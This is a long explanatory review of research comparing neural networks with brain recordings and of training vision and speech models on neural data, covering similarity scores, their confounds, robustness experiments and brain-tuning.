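Only the first row describes something that is clearly a confound. Brains process the meanings of words, so a model that predicts brain activity through word meanings has captured something real about language. But a fixed list of word meanings would predict that activity nearly as well, so there is little evidence that the brain combines words the way GPT2-XL does. Yang and colleagues likewise concluded that the fit between models and brains is robust across languages but is weaker evidence of shared computation than many had thought.

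The other two datasets gave even less support to the original interpretation. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 81.6% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained. In the third dataset, recorded while people listened to stories, GPT2-XL predicted brain activity no better than chance once the researchers stopped splitting the data at random.

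The best evidence that complex features contribute to the score comes from other recordings. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse datasets with a lot of data per person, where such features might matter more. Oota and colleagues had around 4,000 brain images per person for each of reading and listening. Their text models kept most of their fit to language areas after they removed the effects of letter and word counts, but they didn't remove the effects of word meanings. Merlin and Toneva did control for information about individual words, and some of GPT-2's fit remained. Context therefore probably contributes to the score, by an amount that depends on the dataset.

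### Predicting the network from the brain

Units that match nothing in a brain area need not lower a network's regression score, because the encoding model can give them a weight of zero. Suppose a network has a unit that responds to grass, and the brain area has no neurons that do. The unit makes no difference when we predict the neurons from the network. If we instead predict the network's units from the neurons, we predict the grass unit poorly, which shows that the network has something the brain area lacks.

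Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar ran this reverse test on macaque IT and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces and chairs, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects in stylised forms, such as outlines and drawings.

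The preprint *Reverse Predictivity* reports that networks which explained about 50% of the variance in the responses of monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex often contained units that the IT responses could not predict. By contrast, when two monkeys were compared, each animal's neurons predicted the other's about equally well.

Electrodes sample only a small part of IT. If the sample were too small, one monkey's neurons should also have predicted the other's poorly. The recordings from both animals could still have missed the same uncommon kinds of neuron, so the comparison between monkeys makes limited sampling a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

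In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also found that the units best predicted from brain recordings were better than the worst-predicted ones at matching how well people and macaques told objects apart. Kar concludes that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies the brain may not use. However, a unit can respond to pictures without affecting the network's answer, so showing how much the network relies on the worst-predicted units would take a further test, such as switching them off.

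Reverse predictivity also depended on how many dimensions a network's features had, how the network was trained and how well it resisted adversarial examples. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* likewise proposes mapping in both directions with the strictest kind of map that still links one animal's responses to another's.

### Different networks with the same score

Dissimilar networks can all score highly, which suggests that a network does not have to work like the brain to do so. When Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of people watching videos, the highest-scoring networks included V-JEPA 2, which learned from unlabelled video; CLIP, which learned to match images with text; and VGGT, which learned to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions.

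The researchers repeatedly resampled the ten people and recalculated the best network's average score each time. They treated any network whose score fell within the resulting 95% range as tied with the best one. Most brain areas had several such networks.

They then broke the ties by comparing how well each network fit the other visual areas. Activity in one person's V1 has a characteristic relationship with each area of another person's brain, and this profile is very similar from person to person. A network layer that matches V1 should have the same profile. If it predicts higher areas just as well as it predicts V1, it is useful for predicting V1 but a poor model of it, because features in the brain become more complex from one area to the next.

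No network's profile matched the human profiles as closely as people's profiles matched one another. The V-JEPA networks had the highest overall scores but matched the human profiles poorly in most areas. Requiring a good profile match as well as a good score sharply reduced the number of candidate networks for most areas. The human profiles also resembled a map of nerve fibres averaged over 1,065 other people, especially in early visual areas, which suggests that they reflect more than a quirk of the fMRI analysis.

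In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for differences within a single brain area. Suppose an area has two voxels with two repeatable patterns of activity. In the stronger pattern, activity in both voxels rises and falls together, while in the weaker pattern it rises in one voxel as it falls in the other. A network that predicts only the stronger pattern can score almost as well as one that predicts both.

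The researchers identified repeatable patterns by splitting repeated viewings of each picture into two halves and predicting one half from the other. For each pattern u, they calculated

coverage = ‖Qᵀu‖²

where the columns of Q are perpendicular patterns, each of length 1, that together make up the network's predictions. Coverage is 1 if the predictions can fully reproduce the pattern and 0 if they miss it. In the two-voxel example, the weaker network has a coverage of 1 for the shared pattern and 0 for the opposing one.

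Eight people had viewed the same 515 photographs. When one person's brain activity in visual areas V1 to V4 was predicted from another's, the average coverage was 0.96 for the most repeatable pattern and 0.87 over the first ten patterns.

Their most informative comparison was between trained networks and copies with random weights. In 29 cases, the two networks' prediction accuracy was within 0.01. In 23 of these, the networks' coverage differed by more than it usually did between two human brains with near-equal accuracy, and in 21 the trained network had the higher coverage. An accuracy score that is about the same for a trained network and a random one is weak evidence that the network processes images as the brain does. The paired comparison used only one set of random weights for each design, though trained networks also had higher coverage on average when the researchers tried four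 sets.

Two networks can make identical predictions even if one concentrates the useful information in a few units and the other spreads it over thousands. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) tests for this difference by limiting how many units the regression can use. For visual area V2, the models differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units could explain.

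### Changing the size of the object

Another way to separate tied networks is to test whether they can do something the brain is known to do. After seeing a new object once, people can recognise it at a very different size. *Beyond neural predictivity*, by Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues, uses this ability to compare ordinary networks with an updated version of HMAX, an older model of the ventral stream. HMAX analyses each image at several sizes and combines the results from neighbouring sizes, a design based on ideas about the visual cortex.

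With the usual Brain-Score method, HMAX and standard convolutional networks predicted responses in macaque IT about equally well. When the encoding models were fitted using objects at one size and tested on objects at other sizes, the convolutional networks' predictions became much worse, but HMAX's did not. HMAX also matched people at recognising unfamiliar Korean characters at new sizes.

In macaque area V4, some neurons prefer a particular curve in an object's outline and keep that preference when the object's size changes. One study measured how much the preferences of artificial networks shifted with size, where 0 means no shift. HMAX scored 0.08, a vision transformer 0.16, AlexNet 0.61 and ResNet-18 0.75. Only HMAX's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the macaque neurons.

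The experiment doesn't show that HMAX's advantage came entirely from its design. Its training included a penalty for responding differently to the same image at neighbouring sizes, which ranged from about half to twice the original. The other networks were pretrained without that penalty. The results also come from single training runs. The standard score did not reflect HMAX's advantage, whatever its cause.

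### The NeuroAI Turing test

These findings don't establish how similar a network must be to a brain to count as a match. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes that a network should be as similar to a brain as brains are to one another. In Alan Turing's test, a machine had to hold a conversation that could pass for a person's. The new version requires a network to match people or animals in both its behaviour and its internal activity.

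The test begins with any similarity measure, corrected for noise, and two sets of distances:

- between each individual's brain activity and every other individual's
- between the network's activity and each individual's brain activity

A network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the network's distances are not systematically larger.

Some networks come close to this standard. They reach around 90% of the similarity between animals for a classic set of IT recordings, and nearly 90% for mouse visual cortex. Networks remain far below the standard for a frontal area that monkeys use when predicting how objects will move, and have not reached it for hearing or language.

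A network can pass the test most easily when the data are poor. The classic IT recordings come from two monkeys. If we predict each monkey from the other, each set contains only two distances. There are six ways to divide four numbers into two pairs, so a test that reshuffles them can't produce a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. The usual threshold for a significant difference is 0.05, so no network could fail this part of the test, and the result would depend on the comparison of average distances.

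The proposal acknowledges that weak data can make the test too lenient. It treats a pass as a reason to make the test harder by collecting data with more neurons, more varied images and more repeats. It also notes that a network could be more similar to each brain than the brains are to one another, by resembling an average brain.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. In the video study, the best networks would mostly pass with linear regression but not with RSA, and all of them failed when Höfling and colleagues compared profiles across areas. A claim that a network has passed the NeuroAI Turing test therefore means little unless it specifies the brain area, images and measure.

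### The objection from psychology

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2023) argued more broadly that high scores for predicting brain activity or human errors don't show which features of an image produce the match, and that deep networks account for almost none of the findings of psychological research on vision. The Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers* summarises the alternative, which is to run experiments that test specific hypotheses about how models and people solve a task.

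For example, a network that relies on texture can respond much like a brain that relies on shape, because in ordinary photographs things shaped like cats have fur and things shaped like elephants have grey, wrinkled skin. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) separated shape from texture by using images of a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually answered "cat", while standard networks trained on ImageNet usually answered "elephant".

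The journal published replies alongside the article. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues argued that any rival theory must also be a model that takes images as input, and that psychologists' findings should become benchmarks for all such models. Golan and colleagues described neural networks as a language for expressing hypotheses, so one network's failure rules out that network and not the whole approach. Linsley and Serre proposed fixing the failures with better training data and learning methods.

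Malhotra and Bowers (2024) make a related claim, that networks' ability to predict IT depends too heavily on the backgrounds of pictures. Supporters of the NeuroAI Turing test reply that IT itself carries information unrelated to an object's category, so a good model of IT should carry it too. They also say that their test can include controlled psychological experiments.

These replies make a good case for continuing to model vision with neural networks. But none of them shows that a high similarity score is enough to establish how a network works, and much of the original criticism was aimed at that claim. The two sides also agree on more than the exchange suggests, since a benchmark built from psychological experiments would provide much of the evidence that Bowers and colleagues want. They disagree mainly about how heavily the failures of current networks should count against the approach.

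### A microprocessor with every part recorded

Better recordings may not solve most of these problems. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. They simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, without noise.

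"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games. One test removed transistors one at a time, as a researcher might study the effects of damage to a brain area. Some removals stopped only one of the games. A transistor like this would perform some basic operation that only that game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though their job was not to represent brightness. The methods found real patterns in the data, but did not show how the chip uses registers to store numbers and circuits to add them.

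A chip is an imperfect analogy for a brain. Brains tolerate the loss of a single neuron far better than a chip tolerates the loss of a transistor, and they spread information over large populations of neurons, so some of these methods may work better on brains. Jonas and Kording also didn't score artificial networks against the chip, so their result applies to similarity scores only indirectly. It shows that even perfect recordings and the ability to remove any part may not reveal the steps of a computation. A network that matched such recordings therefore might not explain those steps either.

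*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* argues that explanations should be easier to find in a network than in a brain, because researchers can inspect every calculation the network makes. They had the same access to the chip. To use that access, researchers need a specific idea of what a system computes and an experiment that could prove the idea wrong. Rodríguez and colleagues had both when they changed the size of the objects.

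## Training vision networks on neural recordings

Mineault and colleagues use the term "neural data augmentation" for adding brain recordings to a network's training. Most work on it aims to make networks harder to fool.

To build an adversarial example, an attacker computes how the network's loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. A limit, ε, keeps the change small:

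choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and δ is the change. Pixel brightness usually has 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255, so ε = 3/255 allows a change of three levels. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can barely see a change of that size, yet it can make a network fail badly. Even plainly visible noise doesn't fool people under normal viewing conditions.

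Larger training sets have not closed this gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Robustness improved with more data, but by less and less, and the best models still failed on images that people handled easily.

Training on labels alone may not teach a network to rely on robust features. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained this way often rely on texture more than shape. A tiny change to the pixels can wipe out a faint texture. If an animal's visual system relies on features that survive such changes, its responses to ordinary photographs should reflect that, and a network trained to match those responses might learn to rely on the same features without being trained on adversarial examples.

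Adversarial training, the established defence, is more direct. Developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. This takes much more computation and usually makes the network less accurate on clean images, but any method based on recordings has to be compared with it.

### One training step

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used a combined loss, L(task) + λ · L(neural), whose second term compares the network with the mouse visual cortex. For any two photographs that the mice had seen,

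L(neural) = [arctanh(S network) − arctanh(S brain)]²

where S is the similarity between the responses to the two photographs. It is 1 if the patterns of activity are the same (apart from their overall strength), 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Each training step starts with a batch of labelled pictures. If the network gives one picture's correct label a probability of 0.7, the task loss for that picture is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The program then runs pairs of photographs that the mice saw through the same network. If the similarity for one pair is 0.5 in the mouse and 0.4 in the network, the neural loss is (0.549 − 0.424)², or 0.016. With λ = 20, the value Li and colleagues used, this adds 0.32 and brings the total to about 0.67. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce this total. The labelled pictures and the photographs shown to the mice can come from different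 collections, so the animals don't have to see every picture in the training set.

The arctanh function penalizes errors more heavily when two responses are very similar. The penalty for a network similarity of 0.8 where the mouse has 0.9 would be almost nine times as large as for 0.4 where the mouse has 0.5.

Li and colleagues trained their network to match the similarities between neural responses to different images, rather than to predict each neuron's firing. Predicting firing would have involved fitting a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron, and that fit could have let the network score well without changing much.

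### Four experiments

In the mouse experiment, Li and colleagues used a microscope to record about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1 while mice on a treadmill looked at 5,100 grey photographs. Most photographs appeared only once, so the responses were very noisy. They therefore trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses and calculated the similarities from its predictions. They used these similarities to train ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. When the pictures had the heaviest random noise, this network labelled about 50% of them correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained in the usual way.

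The IT experiment by Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used 188 neurons and 2,880 images, with a loss based on CKA. According to Mineault and colleagues, accuracy under adversarial attack rose by 20.9 percentage points on the kind of image the monkeys had seen, and by 11.1 points on photographs from another collection. The attacks were very weak, though, and the first allowed each pixel to change by only about a quarter of one brightness level.

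**VOneNet** builds the recordings into the network's design instead of its loss. It began with an observation in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) that, across 30 networks, those that better predicted responses in macaque V1 were also harder to fool (a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks).

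The researchers then replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a fixed model of V1. The model contains 512 sets of filters that detect edges of various sizes and orientations, in proportions taken from published recordings. Half of them imitate V1's simple cells and half its complex cells, which are less sensitive to an edge's exact position. The model also adds random noise that grows with each unit's activation, as it does in real neurons. The rest of the network learns from labels in the usual way. This front end raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 51.1% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 71.7%.

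Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) ran the **joint training experiment** in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques looking at 24,075 images. They then trained a network called VGG-19 both to label pictures and to predict the neurons' responses from one of its middle layers. The balance between the two tasks was learned during training. As in the mouse study, the targets for the neural task were a predictive model's outputs, not the raw recordings. Joint training made the network more robust to 9 of 14 kinds of image damage, mainly noise, blur and digital distortion, although it had trained only on undamaged pictures. It did not improve performance on simulated weather such as snow.

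Mineault and colleagues put the results side by side:

| Recordings used | Network | Test | Gain over the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, about 8,000 neurons | ResNet-18 | Random noise | 22.5 points |
| Macaque IT, 188 neurons | CORnet-S | Weak adversarial attack | 20.9 points |
| Macaque V1, published statistics (VOneNet) | ResNet-50 | Stronger adversarial attack | 37.1 points |
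| Macaque V1, 458 neurons | VGG-19 | 14 kinds of image damage | 9.0% |

The gains aren't comparable because each comes from a different test. The last gain is probably relative, since Safarani and colleagues scored robustness as a ratio of accuracies. VOneNet's designers used 102 V1 neurons to check how well its front end predicted V1, not to build it, although Mineault and colleagues list those neurons as its dataset.

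### How much the recordings contributed

An extra loss term may make a network more robust even if the term contains nothing useful about the brain. Li and colleagues tested this by shuffling the similarities among the pairs of photographs. They measured the smallest change to the pixels that would fool each network, so a larger number means a more robust network. The median was 0.0025 for ordinary training, 0.0030 with shuffled similarities and 0.0034 with the real ones. More than half of the gain therefore did not require the right match between photographs and responses.

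The earlier *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019) reported that training networks to match macaque V1 responses made them more accurate at naming objects, but random data with the same statistics worked about as well. The joint training experiment is better evidence that the recordings themselves help, because its shuffled version brought no benefit.

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) reported the most damaging result for the mouse experiment in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*. They noticed that photographs with similar pixels tended to produce similar predicted responses in mouse V1 (a correlation of 0.83), so they kept the loss and replaced the mouse similarities with a simple rule. The network should respond in nearly the same way to two images if their pixel similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.8. Its responses should be opposite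 if the similarity is below −0.8, and unrelated otherwise.

Networks trained with this rule were about as robust as those trained on the mouse data, though neither was robust to an attack called SimBA. The rule also suggests why training on clean images can improve robustness. Two very similar photographs are like one photograph and a slightly altered copy, so a network that learns to treat them alike also learns to ignore small changes. Training on mouse V1 recordings may have taught networks the same thing, but with more effort.

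VOneNet's recorded statistics also mattered little. When its designers drew the filters evenly from the biological range instead of in the proportions found in V1, accuracy under attack hardly changed (it rose 0.4 points, well within the variation between training runs). Removing the noise lowered that accuracy by 30.6 points. Adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's total gain, so the filters helped as well. The useful part was therefore the general design of edge filters followed by noise, which an engineer could have taken from a textbook. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) later extended the design to the stages of vision before the cortex.

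Neuroscientists disagree about whether to train networks directly on recordings or to use the recordings as a source of general insights. Tuckute and colleagues polled a conference session on the question in 2022. The 35 audience members were more inclined than the 10 speakers and panellists to think that neuroscience was too immature to start collecting data for building networks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

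The strongest recent evidence that recordings contribute something of their own comes from higher visual areas. Shao and colleagues studied networks trained to match activity in one of seven areas of the human ventral stream while learning to label ImageNet photographs. The further along the stream the target area was, the harder the networks were to fool. Matching networks to random signals, or to responses to the wrong photographs, didn't make them harder to fool. A pixel rule can imitate V1 because V1's responses closely follow the pixels, but it's much less likely to explain an advantage that grows towards the areas that represent whole objects.

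Those networks came from earlier work, and the new question was why they were more robust. One popular explanation involved spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry an image's coarse shapes and high frequencies its fine detail. People recognise objects mainly from a narrow middle band, which Shao and colleagues place at 28 to 56 cycles across the image. Networks that relied more on this band were almost always more robust (a rank correlation of 0.98), and those that relied more on the lowest frequencies also tended to be more robust (0.87).

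The researchers then tried to produce the same robustness without any brain data. They scrambled everything outside a chosen frequency band in 30% or 50% of the training images to make the networks rely on that band. Training networks to rely on the middle band didn't make them more robust, and sometimes made them easier to fool. Training them to rely on low frequencies helped a little, though it changed their reliance on frequency far more than matching the brain had. The shift in frequency is therefore probably a side effect of whatever the networks learn from the recordings. Until someone finds out what that is, engineers can't replace these recordings with a simple rule, as Attias and colleagues did for mouse V1.

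Other new work borrows ideas from the brain without using recordings. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, started from the finding that noise in the cortex is correlated across neurons. They measured how attacks shifted the activations in one layer of a small network, then retrained the later layers with noise that varied most in those directions. Under one moderately strong attack, accuracy was 54% with this structured noise and 26% with the same amount of unstructured noise. Noise based on one kind of attack usually protected against others, but noise based on one kind of natural damage, such as motion blur, rarely helped with another. More noise also made the network less accurate on clean images.

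Researchers have also asked whether, conversely, making a network robust makes it more like a brain. The answer seems to depend on what they compare. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine adversarially trained networks and found them no more similar to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary networks were. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that robust networks, unlike standard ones, resemble the brain in how they respond to small changes around a given image. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that robust networks need not sort objects into categories as people do. If so, recordings might still help a developer who wants a robust network's remaining mistakes to be more human.

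### The comparison with adversarial training

The gains in the four experiments look large because they are measured against networks with no defence. Mineault and colleagues consider this a gap in the literature, since a developer who cares about safety would choose between training on recordings and using the best existing defence.

Where the two have been compared, adversarial training usually protects networks against attacks much better than training on neural data does. In the mouse study, the smallest change that fooled the network was 0.0034 with neural data and 0.029 for a leading adversarially trained network, more than eight times as large. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training protects best against the type of attack it uses and can do poorly against others, whereas their method wasn't tuned to any attack.

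VOneNet seems to do better:

| Network | Under attack | Common image damage | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| With adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| VOneNet version | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

On these figures, VOneNet almost equals adversarial training under attack and beats it on everything else, but the attacks that could alter every pixel changed each one by at most one brightness level. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to eight levels, the usual strength for that benchmark. A small network with VOneNet's front end got 9.5% of pictures right, no better than guessing among ten categories, while an adversarially trained one got 31.5%.

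Su and Kempe then replaced the V1 model with a wavelet transform, a standard way of splitting an image into patterns of different sizes, and added plain random noise. This version got 20.7% right under the same attack and was nearly as accurate as the V1 version on clean pictures. Under a second set of attacks, the V1 network scored slightly higher than the adversarially trained network, at 27.6% to 26.2%. That set is meant to be harder, so the V1 network's higher score on it suggests that the random noise interfered with the attacks.

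### A simulation with a robust teacher

Neural data augmentation is hard to test fairly when the recordings are scarce and noisy, so Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. They used an artificial dataset that a program can generate in any quantity. They trained a small convolutional network, the teacher, on a large amount of this data with adversarial training, and then trained new networks, the students, on less data.

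Some students learned only from the teacher's labels. Others also had to match the teacher's pattern of similarities in each of three layers, using clean examples only, much as the network in the mouse experiment had to match V1. With the smallest training set and a fairly strong attack, the students' accuracy was:

| Student's training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's similarities | 62% |
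| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher gave about three-quarters of the benefit of adversarial training, so clean examples can transfer considerable robustness. But combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most one point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that a developer could get the same improvement by roughly doubling the computation spent on adversarial training, which for a small network is far easier than recording from a monkey.

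The simulation favored the method in most ways, because the students could match every unit of the teacher, without noise, on as many examples as the researchers chose to generate. But the choice of teacher may have put the method at a disadvantage. The teacher's robustness came from adversarial training, so matching it could add little for a student that was getting the same training directly. A brain might have learned something that adversarial training doesn't provide, but only if its neurons are more robust than the best artificial networks, and *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that they may not be. People could still be harder to fool than their visual neurons, for instance because they look at a picture for longer or from several angles, but a network would not learn to do that from recordings of brief responses in the ventral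 stream.

### Why noise erased the gain

Mineault and colleagues repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10. Matching the teacher helped again, but the benefit shrank when they added noise to the teacher's activations and disappeared when they added enough.

Noise damages the similarities in two ways. It lowers them, just as it lowers a raw neural predictivity score:

measured similarity ≈ reliability × true similarity

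With a reliability of 0.25 (only a quarter of the variation is repeatable), two photographs with a true similarity of 0.8 will have a measured similarity of about 0.2 on average, so the student learns to separate photographs that the teacher responds to in nearly the same way. The measured values also scatter randomly around this average, and a student that matches the scatter learns noise unrelated to either photograph.

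Showing every photograph many times would average out the noise, but the animal would then see far fewer photographs. A digital twin avoids this trade-off. It can learn what is consistent in a neuron's behaviour from thousands of different photographs, and it gives the same output every time it processes a given image. The small predictive network in the mouse study was an early digital twin. Its similarities had a correlation of 0.73 with those from averaged repeats, compared with only 0.39 for similarities from single presentations. When Li and colleagues trained on the raw data instead, the large gain in robustness did not appear.

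However, a digital twin can pass on only what it has learned. It usually learns from clean images, so it may miss the properties that protect the brain from small changes to an image. As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then tested it with adversarial attacks.

### What success would require

To show that recordings are useful for robustness, researchers would need to add them to the best current defence and beat that defence alone on a standard benchmark, with attacks of the usual strength and the same amount of computation. The recordings would also need to beat substitutes that are easier to obtain, such as pixel similarities or random data with matched statistics. None of the experiments described here has met both conditions. The networks matched to higher areas of the human ventral stream look like the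 best candidates, because their advantage held up against controls with shuffled and random data.

Better recordings may matter more than better loss functions. The animals in the four experiments saw no adversarial images, so the networks were trained only on brain responses to clean photographs. Mineault and colleagues recommend measuring how the brain responds to attacks. Researchers could build a twin, find small changes to a photograph that greatly alter the twin's predicted responses, and show the altered photograph to the animal. If the animal's neural responses barely change, the twin has a weakness that the animal's visual cortex lacks, and researchers can use the new recording to correct the twin. If the responses change as much as the twin predicted, the visual cortex shares the weakness, and training a network to copy its responses won't remove it.

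## Training speech and language models on brain recordings

Speech models turn audio into activations that other software can use, for example to transcribe what someone said. Oota and colleagues found that the fit between these activations and activity in the brain's language areas comes mostly from simple properties of the sound. Brain-tuning is meant to fix this by training the models on brain recordings, usually fMRI, of people listening to stories.

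### How brain-tuning works

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used public recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories from the Moth Radio Hour. This gave them 6.4 hours of audio and 11,543 brain images per person. They tuned a separate copy of each model for each person, with 24 stories for training, two for deciding when to stop and one for testing. Each training step works like this:

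1. The speech model processes 16 seconds of a story and outputs a list of activations for each short slice of sound.
2. The program averages these lists into one.
3. A new layer, the prediction head, uses a weighted sum of the averages to predict the response of each voxel. The researchers kept only the 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person that responded most consistently when the same story was repeated.
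4. The program compares the predictions with the recorded responses, allowing ten seconds for blood oxygen to react.
5. Backpropagation adjusts the weights of the prediction head and of the model's transformer layers. The earliest layers, which extract basic features from the sound, stay fixed.

The loss is the squared error, added up over the voxels:

L = Σᵥ (recorded responseᵥ − predicted responseᵥ)²

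The prediction head does the same job as an encoding model, but training also changes the speech model. The loss has no term for the model's original task, unlike the losses used to train vision networks on recordings, so the model could lose some of what it had learned about speech. The researchers checked for this and found that the tuned models still captured basic properties of sound about as well as before.

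### Results for three speech models

Moussa and colleagues tuned Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes audio, each with about 90 million parameters. The first two had been trained on about 960 hours of speech to fill in hidden stretches, and Whisper had been trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text.

Brain-tuning improved the fit to language areas by about 30% for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. It didn't improve any model's fit to primary auditory cortex. In all three models, the fit to language areas came to depend less on simple sound features.

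The researchers then tested the models on ordinary speech tasks, mostly by training a simple classifier on their activations. In one task, the classifier had to match a request such as "Wake me up at eight o'clock" to one of 46 actions. Brain-tuning helped with every task except recognising emotions, where it made one model slightly better and two slightly worse.

Tuning a model on brain responses to the wrong parts of the stories made it worse. Training Wav2vec 2.0 further on the story audio alone changed little. Training the models to copy the activations of a larger speech model generally helped less than brain-tuning.

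The researchers also trained Wav2vec 2.0 to copy the activations of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for the same stories. This version did slightly better than the brain-tuned one on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. One task was to identify the speech sounds in a clip, and the other was to tell apart three types of sentence that linguists had written or chosen for their sounds. Moussa and colleagues argue that knowledge of meaning helps with these tasks, since copying a text model does. However, both tasks are at least partly about sound, so the request task seems better evidence that brain-tuning improves understanding.

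The benefit also shrank as the speech models grew while the amount of brain data stayed the same. A smaller, brain-tuned HuBERT performed nearly as well as an ordinary HuBERT with 320 million parameters, but a developer could use the larger model instead.

### Learning from several brains at once

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained a single model on brain recordings from three people, who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. They kept the other five people's recordings for testing. Because brains differ in size and shape, they mapped everyone's recordings onto a standard cortical surface, which let them use one prediction head for all three people. For each stretch of audio, they updated the model's weights on each person's recordings in turn, which worked better than averaging the responses.

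The tuned model needed only about a fifth of a new person's data to match the original model's best score at predicting that person's brain activity, whereas a model tuned on one person needed about two-fifths. With all the data, the tuned model's fit was up to 50% better than the original's. The fit also improved for 16 people in another study who had listened to a different story. Needing less data is valuable to neuroscientists because scanner time is scarce.

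The benefit for AI is less clear. When Moussa and Toneva tested the two sound-related tasks again, performance rose with the amount of brain data until it matched that of a model tuned to copy Llama 2, but it did not go higher.

### Training a model to lose its fit to the brain

If similarity to the brain helps a language model, removing that similarity should make the model worse. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this on BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from the Moth Radio Hour.

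They gave each model two heads, one for predicting words and one for predicting brain activity:

L = 0.1 · L(language) + 10 · L(brain)

The brain head learns to predict the recordings. The program reverses the sign of the weight changes that the head's error would cause in the rest of the model, so the model learns to produce activations from which the head can't predict the recordings. The language term keeps the model good at predicting words.

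The control models were trained the same way but with the brain images in shuffled order, so there was no real link between text and brain activity to remove. Merlin and Toneva compared a misaligned model with a control only if the two predicted words about equally well and the misaligned model fit brain activity significantly worse.

The researchers tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, word meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. They trained several pairs of models for each participant, holding out a different part of the text each time. A model's win rate on a dataset is the share of these pairs in which it did significantly better than the other model. For example, if the control did significantly better in three out of four pairs, its win rate on that dataset would be 75%.

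Across all settings, the control models had a significantly higher win rate than the misaligned ones. Merlin and Toneva also brain-tuned each model and compared it with the control and the original pretrained model. The table shows which model had the higher overall win rate in each setting.

| Model and text | Control or misaligned | Brain-tuned or control | Brain-tuned or original |
|---|---|---|---|
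| BERT, *Harry Potter* | Control (p < 0.001) | Brain-tuned (p < 0.001) | No significant advantage for tuning |
| BERT, Moth | Control (p < 0.01) | Brain-tuned (p < 0.001) | Brain-tuned (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | Control (p = 0.055) | Brain-tuned (p < 0.001) | No significant advantage for tuning |
| GPT-2, Moth | Inconsistent | Brain-tuned (p < 0.001) | Brain-tuned (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | Control (p < 0.001) | Brain-tuned (p < 0.001) | Brain-tuned (p < 0.001) |
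| Llama, Moth | Control (p < 0.001) | Brain-tuned (p < 0.001) | Brain-tuned (p < 0.01) |

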